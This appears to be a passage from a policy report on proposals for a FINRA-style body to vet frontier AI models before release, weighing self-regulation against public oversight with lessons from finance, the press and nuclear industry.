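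In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American brokers. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the body would vet models before release and could slow the industry if necessary. Days later, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations) predicted that the two sides could soon agree on the idea, and that its success would depend on the details.

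By mid-September three leading developers were exploring a self-regulatory body of their own, also modelled on FINRA, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Joint Commitment signed two weeks later provided for auditors but no shared body to hear complaints.

Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...*, argues that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Financial history gives this some support. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Four years later, after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly misjudged the housing market, the commission's chairman ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed".

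American law may also require a public supervisor. The Constitution limits how much government power Congress can give a private body, and Frazier's paper asks whether a FINRA for AI would be constitutional. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. A private AI body with legal power to stop a release would probably need similar supervision. Without a statute, such a body could bind developers by contract, as Britain's press regulator IPSO binds publishers, but rivals that agreed to delay one another's products might face an antitrust lawsuit.

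The press and nuclear cases suggest that a useful body would need a majority of outsiders, funding that companies cannot withdraw after a ruling against them, and the right to see documents and interview staff. It could keep technical reports confidential, as INPO does, but send serious findings to the government and publish its decisions on whether a company broke a promise. Insurance might stop companies from leaving. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, proposes requiring developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through an insurer they own together, which could inspect them and charge careless companies more.

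A self-regulatory body for AI would also need a common code. A press council holds every newspaper to the same rules, but each AI developer writes its own framework. A body that only enforced these frameworks would punish a company for breaking an ambitious promise but not one that had promised very little. ARI proposes that the federal government hold every framework to minimum standards, which would remove the advantage of promising less but turn self-regulation into co-regulation.
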